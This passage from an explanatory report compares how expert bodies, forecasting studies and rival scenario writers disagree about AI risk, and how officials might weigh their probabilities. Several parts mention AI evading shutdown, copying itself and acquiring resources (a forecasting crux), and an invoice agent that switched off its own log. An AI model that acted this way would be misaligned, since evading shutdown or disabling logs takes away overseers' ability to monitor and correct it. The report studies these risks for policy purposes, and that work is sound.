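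The team published two short updates in autumn 2025, one on capabilities and one on safeguards, to fill the gap before the next edition. The 2026 edition has still aged quickly. It covers evidence published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and it describes long-term autonomous operation as "not yet feasible". A year later, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the chapter's reassurance about current systems now applies only to the systems of 2025.

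### The United Nations panel

The United Nations General Assembly set up its own scientific panel on AI in 2025. The United Nations' *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provide for two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa of the Philippines hold these posts. The 40 members serve in a personal capacity.

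This panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement, but it is unclear how the panel should do so, because its founding resolution left open how it would settle its rules of procedure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) presents the panel's first findings. Its disclaimer describes the text as a "broad consensus" and adds that nobody "is expected to endorse every single point", but it does not identify the points on which members differed. The executive summary warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes, and that reliable ways of keeping control over highly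 autonomous systems are lacking. It does not mention that some experts consider a catastrophic loss of control implausible. Its account of the evidence dilemma is also one-sided, because it warns plainly that evidence may come too late but gives no such warning about rules that come too early.

A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues accused the panel of smoothing over its disagreements (*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, 2026). They argue that forty experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and that the value of such a panel lies in making those disagreements visible. They want the panel to publish how it defines consensus and treats minority positions. They also warn against letting governments approve a summary for policymakers line by line, as the United Nations' climate panel does.

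Consensus has some value because the members include scientists from the United States, China and Russia, and a sentence they all accept is worth more than one accepted by a group of like-minded researchers. But readers benefit only if they know which sentences all the members accept, and they cannot tell from the disclaimer, which covers the whole document.

Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gives less attention to the harms of existing systems. They think this emphasis resembles the research interests of some prominent members. The complaint applies only partly to the executive summary, which begins its discussion of risks with present harms, such as AI-generated images of child abuse and deaths linked to chatbots that reinforced users' beliefs.

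The same complaint applies more strongly to the International AI Safety Report, which chose to concentrate on emerging risks. Bengio and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest. They acknowledge that the evidence is weak, and that for future risks it comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Their defence is reasonable, but how much attention a possible disaster deserves depends partly on how likely it is, and neither body gives a probability for loss of control.

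An official who finds the same warning in both documents should not count it as two independent opinions. Besides Bengio, at least four members of the United Nations panel worked on one or more editions of the International AI Safety Report, as writers, senior advisers or government nominees. Both bodies also draw on much of the same research, such as measurements of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete is increasing.

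The first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), so the panel still has time to adopt a procedure for dissent. One model is the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, which would let an advisory council add dissenting opinions to the annual report as footnotes. The council could also change the report's wording by a two-thirds majority, which might leave a minority view only in a footnote.

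The 2024 interim edition suggests that few people will use an optional footnote, and those who do may write about tone. The co-chairs could instead ask every member the same few questions and print the answers, since forty short ones would fit on two pages. They could ask, for example, how likely loss of control is by a given year and what evidence would change the member's mind.

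## Sceptics and concerned experts compared: the adversarial collaboration and its numbers

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked 22 people how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and what evidence would change their minds. Half were sceptics who thought it very unlikely, and half were seriously concerned. They spent eight weeks on an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what would settle the disagreement.

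The two sides ended almost as far apart as they began. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among sceptics and fell from 25 to 20 per cent among concerned participants. The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments had begun to take AI risk seriously, which had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. These estimates are opinions from 2023, when GPT-4 had just come out.

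### Who took part

The project followed a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a median of 0.38 per cent. Critics thought the two groups had hardly engaged with each other, so the institute tried again with fewer people and more time.

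The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The two groups argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. On each call, they had to summarise each other's views before looking for evidence that might settle the disagreement.

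The institute picked people for their conclusions, as the organisers of Team B had in 1976, but it picked them from both ends of the range of opinion. That makes the arguments more useful, but it also means that the gap between 0.12 and 20 per cent does not show how opinion is spread among experts in general. Another weakness is that nearly all the sceptics were generalist forecasters, while all the concerned participants knew the field well. Some of the apparent dispute about AI may be a difference between two professions, and sceptical AI researchers might have given other reasons.

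### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four reasons why the two groups might disagree:

1. They had not engaged enough to understand each other.
2. They expected different things to happen by 2030.
3. They expected different things to happen in the longer run.
4. They disagreed about something more basic than AI.

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason for the disagreement. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written. For example, several sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong in sequence, so the whole chain was improbable even if the individual steps were not. The concerned group could repeat this argument, and one of its members countered that survival would also require many things to go right. However, the researchers themselves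 judged how well the lists matched, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

Expectations for 2030 explained only a little of the gap. The longer run explained much more, as these median answers show.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
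| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The very bad outcomes in the fourth row include extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in human well-being. The two groups nearly agree on how likely these outcomes are over a thousand years, and both expect very capable AI this century, but they differ greatly on how soon it would become dangerous.

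This reflected different assumptions about what is normal. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted without a real example.

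### What would change their minds

A crux is a question whose answer would change the view of one or both sides. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 candidate cruxes and made forecasts on 37 of them, usually spending about ten minutes on each. For each of the 37, people estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated how likely each person must think a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

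| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes / if no | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
| Median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
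| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 10% | 20% / 23.8% |
| American economy grows by 4% a year or more | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 25% |

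(Each figure is a group's median, and the middle person differs from cell to cell, so the figures in a row need not fit together exactly.)

Economic growth, a common topic in arguments about AI, did not matter to the median person on either side. The most informative question for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. That is sensible if the peers would be responding to new evidence, but the question is nearly useless in a briefing, because the official still has to ask what evidence would change the peers' minds.

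The sceptics' low estimates also limited how informative they could expect any question to be. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of ever raising it to 1 per cent, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent is already the full 0.1 per cent. A very confident person will therefore find few questions informative, however open-minded they are.

The crux about evading shutdown was the best for bringing the two sides together. The researchers illustrate it with a pair they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, initially put the risk at 0.20 per cent, and Yael put it at 22.9 per cent.

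| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer is known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Evaluators find the three abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Evaluators do not find them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Combining the pair's forecasts gives about a 22 per cent chance that evaluators will find the abilities. The expected gap is then about 21.7 points, only one point narrower than before. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues prefer, the crux removes about 5 per cent of the disagreement. The gap narrows only if evaluators don't find the abilities. If they do, Yael becomes much more worried and Blake hardly moves, so a frightening test result might not produce the consensus an official expects. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising their forecast tenfold, but only to 1 per cent.

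The wording could cause trouble in 2030 as well, because two people could agree on what an AI had done and still disagree about whether it counted as evading shutdown. Evading shutdown might mean renting computers from several companies and running a copy on each, or it might mean breaking into guarded data centres, which is far harder.

### What has happened since

Most of the questions run until 2030, but the one about mathematics seems to have been answered. The question was whether an AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. A panel of researchers at the project's funder has to rule formally on whether prompts to an AI produced the key pieces of the proof.

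Neither group expected the proof. The sceptics gave it a 20 per cent chance and the concerned group 10 per cent, for Brier scores of 0.64 and 0.81 (lower is better). The sceptics did slightly better here, although they gave lower odds to most other advances in AI. Judging by the answers both groups gave in 2023, the proof should hardly change either side's view of the risk, though it should make the concerned group a little less worried. People gave these answers quickly and left few written reasons, so it is hard to say why.

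Participants in the 2022 tournament also expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. In July 2026 AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies had scored 100 per cent on that year's problems. The experts were closer on that question, but the two groups did about equally well overall. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reached that result by scoring the tournament's 169 participants on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, so officials can't yet use track records to choose between the groups.

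Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a larger survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to a summary of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast they would come. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that in 2026 the panel repeated a question from 2025 about those effects. Repeating a question over years shows whether experts change their minds better than an eight-week project does.

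The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked its panel about a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population. The 2023 definition of catastrophe was far stricter, so a higher figure from this panel would not show that anyone had become more worried.

One of the old cruxes has already led to an argument over a summary. In 2023 the sceptics put the chance that an AI would out-forecast a team of ten superforecasters by 2030 at 19 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 33 per cent. The institute's panel asked a related question and published the answers in February 2026. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complained that the institute's blog post left out nuance in the full report. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but if its complaint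 is fair, the blog post is a small example of stage 3 loss, even though the institute specialises in measuring disagreement.

Adversarial collaborations rarely end in agreement. When *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether theirs had changed anyone's beliefs, about 34 per cent said it had, 24 per cent said it had not, and 41 per cent gave a complicated answer. The institute's project is more useful to an official for showing where the two sides disagree than as an attempt to settle the dispute.

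### Sorting the premises of 364 interviews

Such a map usually requires months of the participants' time. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to draw one from public interviews instead. They used nearly all the episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026, which include long conversations with many AI researchers and executives. Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones, and a third model settled the differences.

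The models sorted every premise into one of five types. They then made 9,182 pairs, each with one optimistic and one pessimistic argument about existential risk, and judged that the conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of them. Within those pairs they looked for the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the others were settled.

| Type of premise | Example | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
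|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Gradual progress lets developers add safeguards step by step | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | Claims that nobody can test are not science | about 5% | about 4% |

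The guests talked mostly about facts but disagreed mostly about causes and the future. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. The analysis reduces their dispute to three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could contain a rogue one, and whether people's long record of finding countermeasures to new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt.

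Other disputes about AI followed a different pattern. Nearly half the root disagreements about jobs were about forecasts. Disagreements over whether AI companions are good for people were more about values and what counts as a genuine relationship, though there were too few arguments to be sure.

To check the method, two doctoral students themselves extracted arguments from 30 of the interview summaries and then examined what the models had extracted. In the first round, in November 2025, one or both students had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments. After the researchers revised the method, both students accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found no invented arguments. This is good evidence that the models can extract arguments, but it is weakened because the second round reused the same 30 summaries and language models had written them. The students also did not check the later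 step in which the models decided what each pair disagreed about, and the main finding depends on that step.

Koçak and colleagues point out that the adversarial collaboration, using a different method, also found no clash of moral values. But the collaboration found that the two sides trusted different kinds of argument, which none of the five types covers. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not separate disputes about AI from disputes about what counts as good grounds for a belief. The investor Marc Andreessen's complaint that arguments for existential risk can't be tested is about grounds for belief, but the models split it into a fact, a definition and an evaluation.

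They hope that research can narrow causal disputes and that forecasts will converge as evidence comes in. For existential risk, this may take a long time. Participants in the adversarial collaboration searched for evidence that would arrive by 2030, and the best they found was expected to resolve 5 per cent of their disagreement.

### What a single pooled probability hides

An official who hears all this may still ask for one number. The plain average of the final medians, 0.12 and 20 per cent, is about 10 per cent. The geometric mean of the odds, which Rosenberg and colleagues use to combine the two forecasts in a pair, gives about 1.7 per cent. If a safeguard is justified only when the probability of catastrophe is above 5 per cent, the policy depends on a choice of averaging method that the official will probably never hear about.

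Neither method is neutral either. By the end of the project, every sceptic's estimate was 2 per cent or lower and every concerned participant's was 2.4 per cent or higher, so an estimate of 10 per cent reflects a concerned person's view and 1.7 per cent reflects a sceptic's.

A pooled figure also doesn't show how the disagreement depends on timing. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years are close, so they might agree on building an institution meant to last for centuries but disagree about an emergency law. Nor does it show which new evidence to watch for. A finding that AI can evade shutdown would multiply the median sceptic's estimate by ten but barely change the median concerned participant's.

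Averaging reduced the errors of the 50 British analysts who judged a captive's tribe. It works best when people make different mistakes about the same problem. But the sceptics and the concerned experts have rival theories of how AI will develop, and if one theory is roughly right, the average is a poor guide. *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty* cites philosophers who object to averaging the beliefs of experts who disagree, because the result may look more precise than it is. These philosophers would keep a set of probabilities instead.

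The official has to decide, and she can weight the two groups' figures herself. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the safeguard is worth buying if she thinks there is at least a one-in-four chance that the concerned group has the better theory (0.25 × 20 per cent is 5 per cent, and the sceptics' figure adds almost nothing). She can ask her advisers how likely that is and argue about their answers, which she could not do with a figure of 10 per cent.

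### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

Even one expert's probability can leave out a lot of information. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that probability suits chance better than epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Lohn works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. "P(doom)" is a common nickname for the probability that AI will destroy humanity.

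The main example is a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. How likely is the die to land on a star?

- One side in six certainly has a star. This share, 17 per cent, is the Belief in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it.
- Four sides in six could have a star, the one you saw and the three you didn't. This share, 67 per cent, is the Plausibility, meaning whatever the evidence against a star leaves open.
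- One of the three sides you saw has a star, so a reasonable guess at the probability is 33 per cent.

Lohn proposes writing such a judgment as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. Dividing the first number by the sum of the first two gives a probability that leaves ignorance out.

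In 2023 the median concerned participant began at 25 per cent. The table gives three things that such a person might have meant.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% |

The expert in the top row knows everything relevant and thinks the outcome is random, with a one-in-four chance of catastrophe, so more research would waste money. The expert in the middle row knows almost nothing, and the little she knows suggests odds of three to one against catastrophe. In her case, research might be the best use of money if it can reduce her ignorance. The bottom row describes somebody who says "probability" but means Belief.

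The formula in the last column is the weakest part of the proposal. It assumes that the unseen sides of the die resemble the seen ones. If half of the unseen sides had stars, the probability would be 42 per cent instead of 33. That difference is modest, but in the middle row the same change raises the probability from 25 per cent to almost exactly 50. The bottom row is worse, because the formula gives a 100 per cent probability of catastrophe when somebody has moderate evidence for it and none against it.

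The triplets can still show where two people differ. Lohn notes that a sceptic at [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and a concerned expert at [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would give probabilities of 0.1 and 25 per cent, although both see equally little evidence that catastrophe will happen. They would disagree only about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. This is mathematically possible but probably doesn't describe the 2023 groups, since the concerned participants had arguments for expecting disaster that the sceptics rejected. Many on both sides stressed how uncertain their forecasts were, and one called hers a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate", but the figures of 0.12 and 20 per cent don't show that uncertainty.

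### Combining two experts who disagree

The appendix to the brief explains how to merge two triplets. In an invented example, a concerned expert gives [0.6, 0.1, 0.3] and a sceptic gives [0.1, 0.7, 0.2]. One multiplies each of the concerned expert's numbers by each of the sceptic's and notes what the two opinions have in common.

| | Sceptic: will happen (0.1) | Sceptic: won't happen (0.7) | Sceptic: doesn't know (0.2) |
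|---|---|---|---|
| **Concerned: will happen (0.6)** | 0.06 for | 0.42 conflict | 0.12 for |
| **Concerned: won't happen (0.1)** | 0.01 conflict | 0.07 against | 0.02 against |
| **Concerned: doesn't know (0.3)** | 0.03 for | 0.21 against | 0.06 unknown |

The cells add up to 0.21 for catastrophe, 0.30 against, 0.06 unknown and 0.43 in conflict. Two rules are commonly used to deal with the conflict. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, which gives [0.21, 0.30, 0.49]. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest, which gives roughly [0.37, 0.53, 0.11]. The range for catastrophe is wide under Yager's rule, from a Belief of 21 per cent to a Plausibility of 70, but only 37 to 47 per cent under Dempster's, so a reader who saw only the second result might suppose that the experts nearly agreed.

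Critics of these methods, including the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh in the 1980s, have long objected that Dempster's rule gives odd results when opinions conflict strongly. In the case of the invoice agent that switched off its log, suppose one engineer is 99 per cent certain that the permissions were wrong, and another is 99 per cent certain that the instruction was too loose. Each gives the remaining 1 per cent to misalignment. Misalignment is the only explanation that both allow, and multiplying their two figures for it gives 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards everything else and scales this up to 100 per cent, so the combined result is certainty about an explanation that both engineers think very unlikely.

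Yager's rule avoids this by reporting 99.99 per cent ignorance, which is harmless but gives the minister almost no information. A defender of Dempster's rule would blame the engineers for leaving no room for being wrong. If each engineer moves 10 percentage points from their favourite explanation to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a sensible result, with about 47 per cent for each of the two ordinary explanations and 1 per cent for misalignment. The method therefore works if experts admit ignorance but fails badly if they are overconfident.

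Both rules also assume that the experts are independent, but most people who study AI risk have read the same papers. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each number in the two triplets and scales the results to add up to one. It works well on the brief's example, in which the experts are close. But one expert might be at [0.25, 0, 0.75], with some evidence for catastrophe and none against, and another at [0.001, 0.999, 0], nearly certain that it won't happen. The zeros make the second and third pooled numbers zero, so the result is complete certainty of catastrophe.

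Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give strange and varied results, and values them mainly for describing evidence clearly. That is a good reason to collect the triplets and leave them uncombined. A briefing could show the sceptic's three numbers beside the concerned expert's, in plain words if possible. The brief mainly recommends that officials who ask an expert for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong it is that the event won't. This requires no mathematics.

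### Has anyone tried it on officials?

Nobody seems to have tested the format on officials. Lohn had not yet seen anyone explore Belief and Plausibility for AI risk. The nearest evidence comes from the 2017 experiments on national security officials, but those did not include anything like a triplet.

Experts have had less practice at estimating Belief than at estimating probability, so they may do it worse. Officials may mistake a Plausibility of 99.7 per cent for a probability, when it can reflect a lack of knowledge. Lohn expects that such high figures might lead governments to adopt more aggressive policies and sees this as an advantage of the method, but a policy adopted because a minister misread a number would be hard to defend.

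This format would not be difficult to test. Researchers could tell some officials only that an expert puts a risk at 25 per cent, and give the others either the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. All the officials would then decide how to divide a fixed budget between safeguards and research. If the format works, those who see the second triplet should spend more on research than those who see the first, without treating the high Plausibility as a forecast of disaster.

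## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: a joint statement by rivals

Rival experts can also write a joint statement of what they agree on. In April 2025, two groups published long, incompatible accounts of the future of AI, "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology", and both drew more readers than the groups expected. That November, members of both groups signed an article listing eleven points of agreement. By the end of 2026, events had at least partly contradicted two of their shared forecasts.

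### Two stories about the same technology

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI to do AI research. Each model helps build a better one, so progress keeps accelerating. *AI 2027* measures the speedup with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

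| Date in the scenario | What the AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Help with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Engineer almost as well as the top human experts | 3 |
| March 2027 | Outdo the best human coders, fast and cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of the research, with a few humans still adding value | 10 |
| September 2027 | AI research better than any human | 50 |

In March OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but the multiplier is only 4 because coding is just one part of research. If coding took no time and nothing else changed, a multiplier of 4 would mean that a quarter of the original work remained. The jump from 4 to 50 depends on AI taking over that remaining work, which includes deciding what experiments to run. If nobody slows down, superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every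 cognitive task, follows in December 2027.

The AI 2027 authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people a specific hypothesis to examine, even if it is unlikely.

The rival account is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the latter one of the sceptical advisers to the International AI Safety Report. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect large effects, but over decades, because each new method has to be turned into products, people have to learn to use them, and firms and laws have to change. Electric generators brought little visible productivity gain for nearly 40 years, until factory owners redesigned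 their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect slow effects even if AI research sped up without limit, because they think both benefits and risks come mainly from using AI rather than inventing it.

The AI 2027 team replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that this evidence came from the most cautious users, while the boldest set the pace. Hospitals may take years to buy a tool that predicts sepsis, but 76 per cent of doctors in one study already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The team's scenario also needs only the AI companies, the government and the armed forces to adopt AI early. This reply is good for research inside AI companies, which can use their own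 models as soon as they work, but weaker for the rest of the economy, where the team concedes there are more barriers.

### Why the two stories are hard to average

Many readers looked for a position halfway between the two. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in their AI as Normal Technology newsletter why they thought this was difficult. Each account is a set of connected beliefs about cause and effect, so someone who takes a few from each may end up with beliefs that contradict one another. They added that if they were wrong, they would probably be "wrong wholesale".

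A policy compromise could also weaken defences against both superintelligence and dependence on a few companies. Restricting who may build powerful AI might help to contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, it mainly hands the market to a few companies and leaves everyone dependent on their models. Encouraging open models, which anyone can download, has the opposite effects.

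There is more middle ground than this suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, so a person can accept one set and reject the other. The journalist Derek Thompson did so in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), which asked whether AI is normal. Kapoor and Narayanan summarise the answer as mixed. Thompson expects jobs to change slowly but fears that AI will quickly become dangerous in many fields, and thinks this justifies restrictions on what companies may release. These views are consistent because, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out, an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI before doing harm.

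### The workshop that could not find a near-term dispute

In July 2025, Kapoor, Larsen and the researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on what appears to be the same workshop, and Larsen is one of the authors. They found that people talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automated research would develop:

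- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of the research, each bottleneck gives way, and progress compounds.
- **Fizzle:** AI does a growing share, but each improvement yields too little to drive the next one.
- **Amdahl's law:** some tasks resist automation, and overall progress can go no faster than people can do them. (The name comes from a rule about speeding up computers.)
- **Expanding pie:** researchers keep discovering new work that only humans can do.

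All four begin with AI taking over more and more tasks, which helps explain why the participants' near-term forecasts were so similar, but also makes the dispute hard to settle. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, one side saw a basic limitation and the other saw clumsy software that somebody would soon fix. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data may not resolve the disagreement in advance, because each side can explain why contrary evidence is temporary.

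### What they signed

Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published the results as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk. Carlini wrote the first draft, and the others edited it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen signed for the AI 2027 side.

Much of the article is about "strong AGI", which it defines as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, at least as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply. The first five points are mostly forecasts.

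| Shared forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Until strong AGI arrives, AI will not operate autonomously for long periods | Wrong for some tasks |
| Strong AGI within a decade would not be a normal technology | Untested |
| AI may match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| AI may still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029 | Too early to judge |
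| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and people will still do most jobs | Holds so far |
| In early 2029 AI will not be able to discover new science independently | Wrong for mathematics |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Too vague to score |

Two of the signatories themselves supplied evidence against the first forecast. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the announcement, partly because the "single prompt" given to the agents was thousands of lines long. But they accepted that the project added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

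The remaining points are mostly about policy. Both sides want AI developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to check them, and the law to protect whistleblowers. They also want governments to hire people who understand AI and to watch for any company rapidly improving its AI in secret. They would not let today's AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy.

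### The mathematics of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The result came from the company's internal model (Guillen 2026, *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*). On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 research papers. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, called the release a watershed and wrote that AI was now "undeniably capable" of groundbreaking work in many areas, although some of the papers were wrong. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

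The shared forecast was about early 2029, but AI is unlikely to lose an ability it had in 2026. Defenders of the forecast could still point to the word "independently", which the joint article does not define. The announcement of the Riemann proof, quoted in Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026), describes a collaboration, with a person "working with Claude", Anthropic's model. This defence is harder to make for the Navier–Stokes result, unless "independently" means that the AI must also choose its own problems.

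None of this shows that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the world outside mathematics. Their main argument about science was that some knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials, and that society will not let anyone speed those up very much. Mathematicians can check a proof without such experiments, so this limit matters least in mathematics. The proofs do not confirm AI 2027 either, because proving a theorem is different from choosing a good research direction, which AI 2027 predicted would be harder to automate. Calegari adds that the October papers made "barely a dent" in the general problems of the Langlands program, a major research effort in number theory.

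The forecast failed in the direction that favours AI 2027, since AI advanced faster than both sides expected. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in 2025 that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. That follows from their theory, but it means that no discovery by AI could count against it, just as no evidence in the invoice matrix counted against misalignment. They did make other claims that could be proved wrong. They would count strong AGI within a decade as a failure of their view, and they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

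### A mistake both sides made

Agreement between rivals is weaker evidence for a forecast when the same assumption could mislead both sides. Suppose each side gets one near-term forecast in five wrong. Both will be wrong about the same forecast 4 per cent of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but this could rise to 20 per cent if the same assumption misleads them both. The two sides had been debating each other for months and had much of the same evidence, so their mistakes were probably related. Sceptics and concerned experts shared a similar blind spot in the adversarial collaboration of 2023, when both thought a famous proof unlikely.

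The joint article forecast, in one sentence, that people would still do most jobs and that AI would not discover new science. By the end of 2026 the first forecast still held and the second did not. This fits a third hypothesis, that AI overtakes people first in work where answers are easy to check, while jobs and institutions change slowly. Both groups had made points that suggest this hypothesis. The AI 2027 team noted that self-improvement had already worked on mathematics problems with clear answers. Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted a program that mastered chess in hours with self-driving cars, which took two decades. A briefing that presented only the two named camps would still have left out this hypothesis at stage 1.

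### What an official can use

The joint article applies the test from the invoice example to a dispute that nobody can yet settle. If a policy is worth having under both views, an official can adopt it without deciding who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor call such policies "no regret". The last two rows of the table show their view of policies that fail the test.

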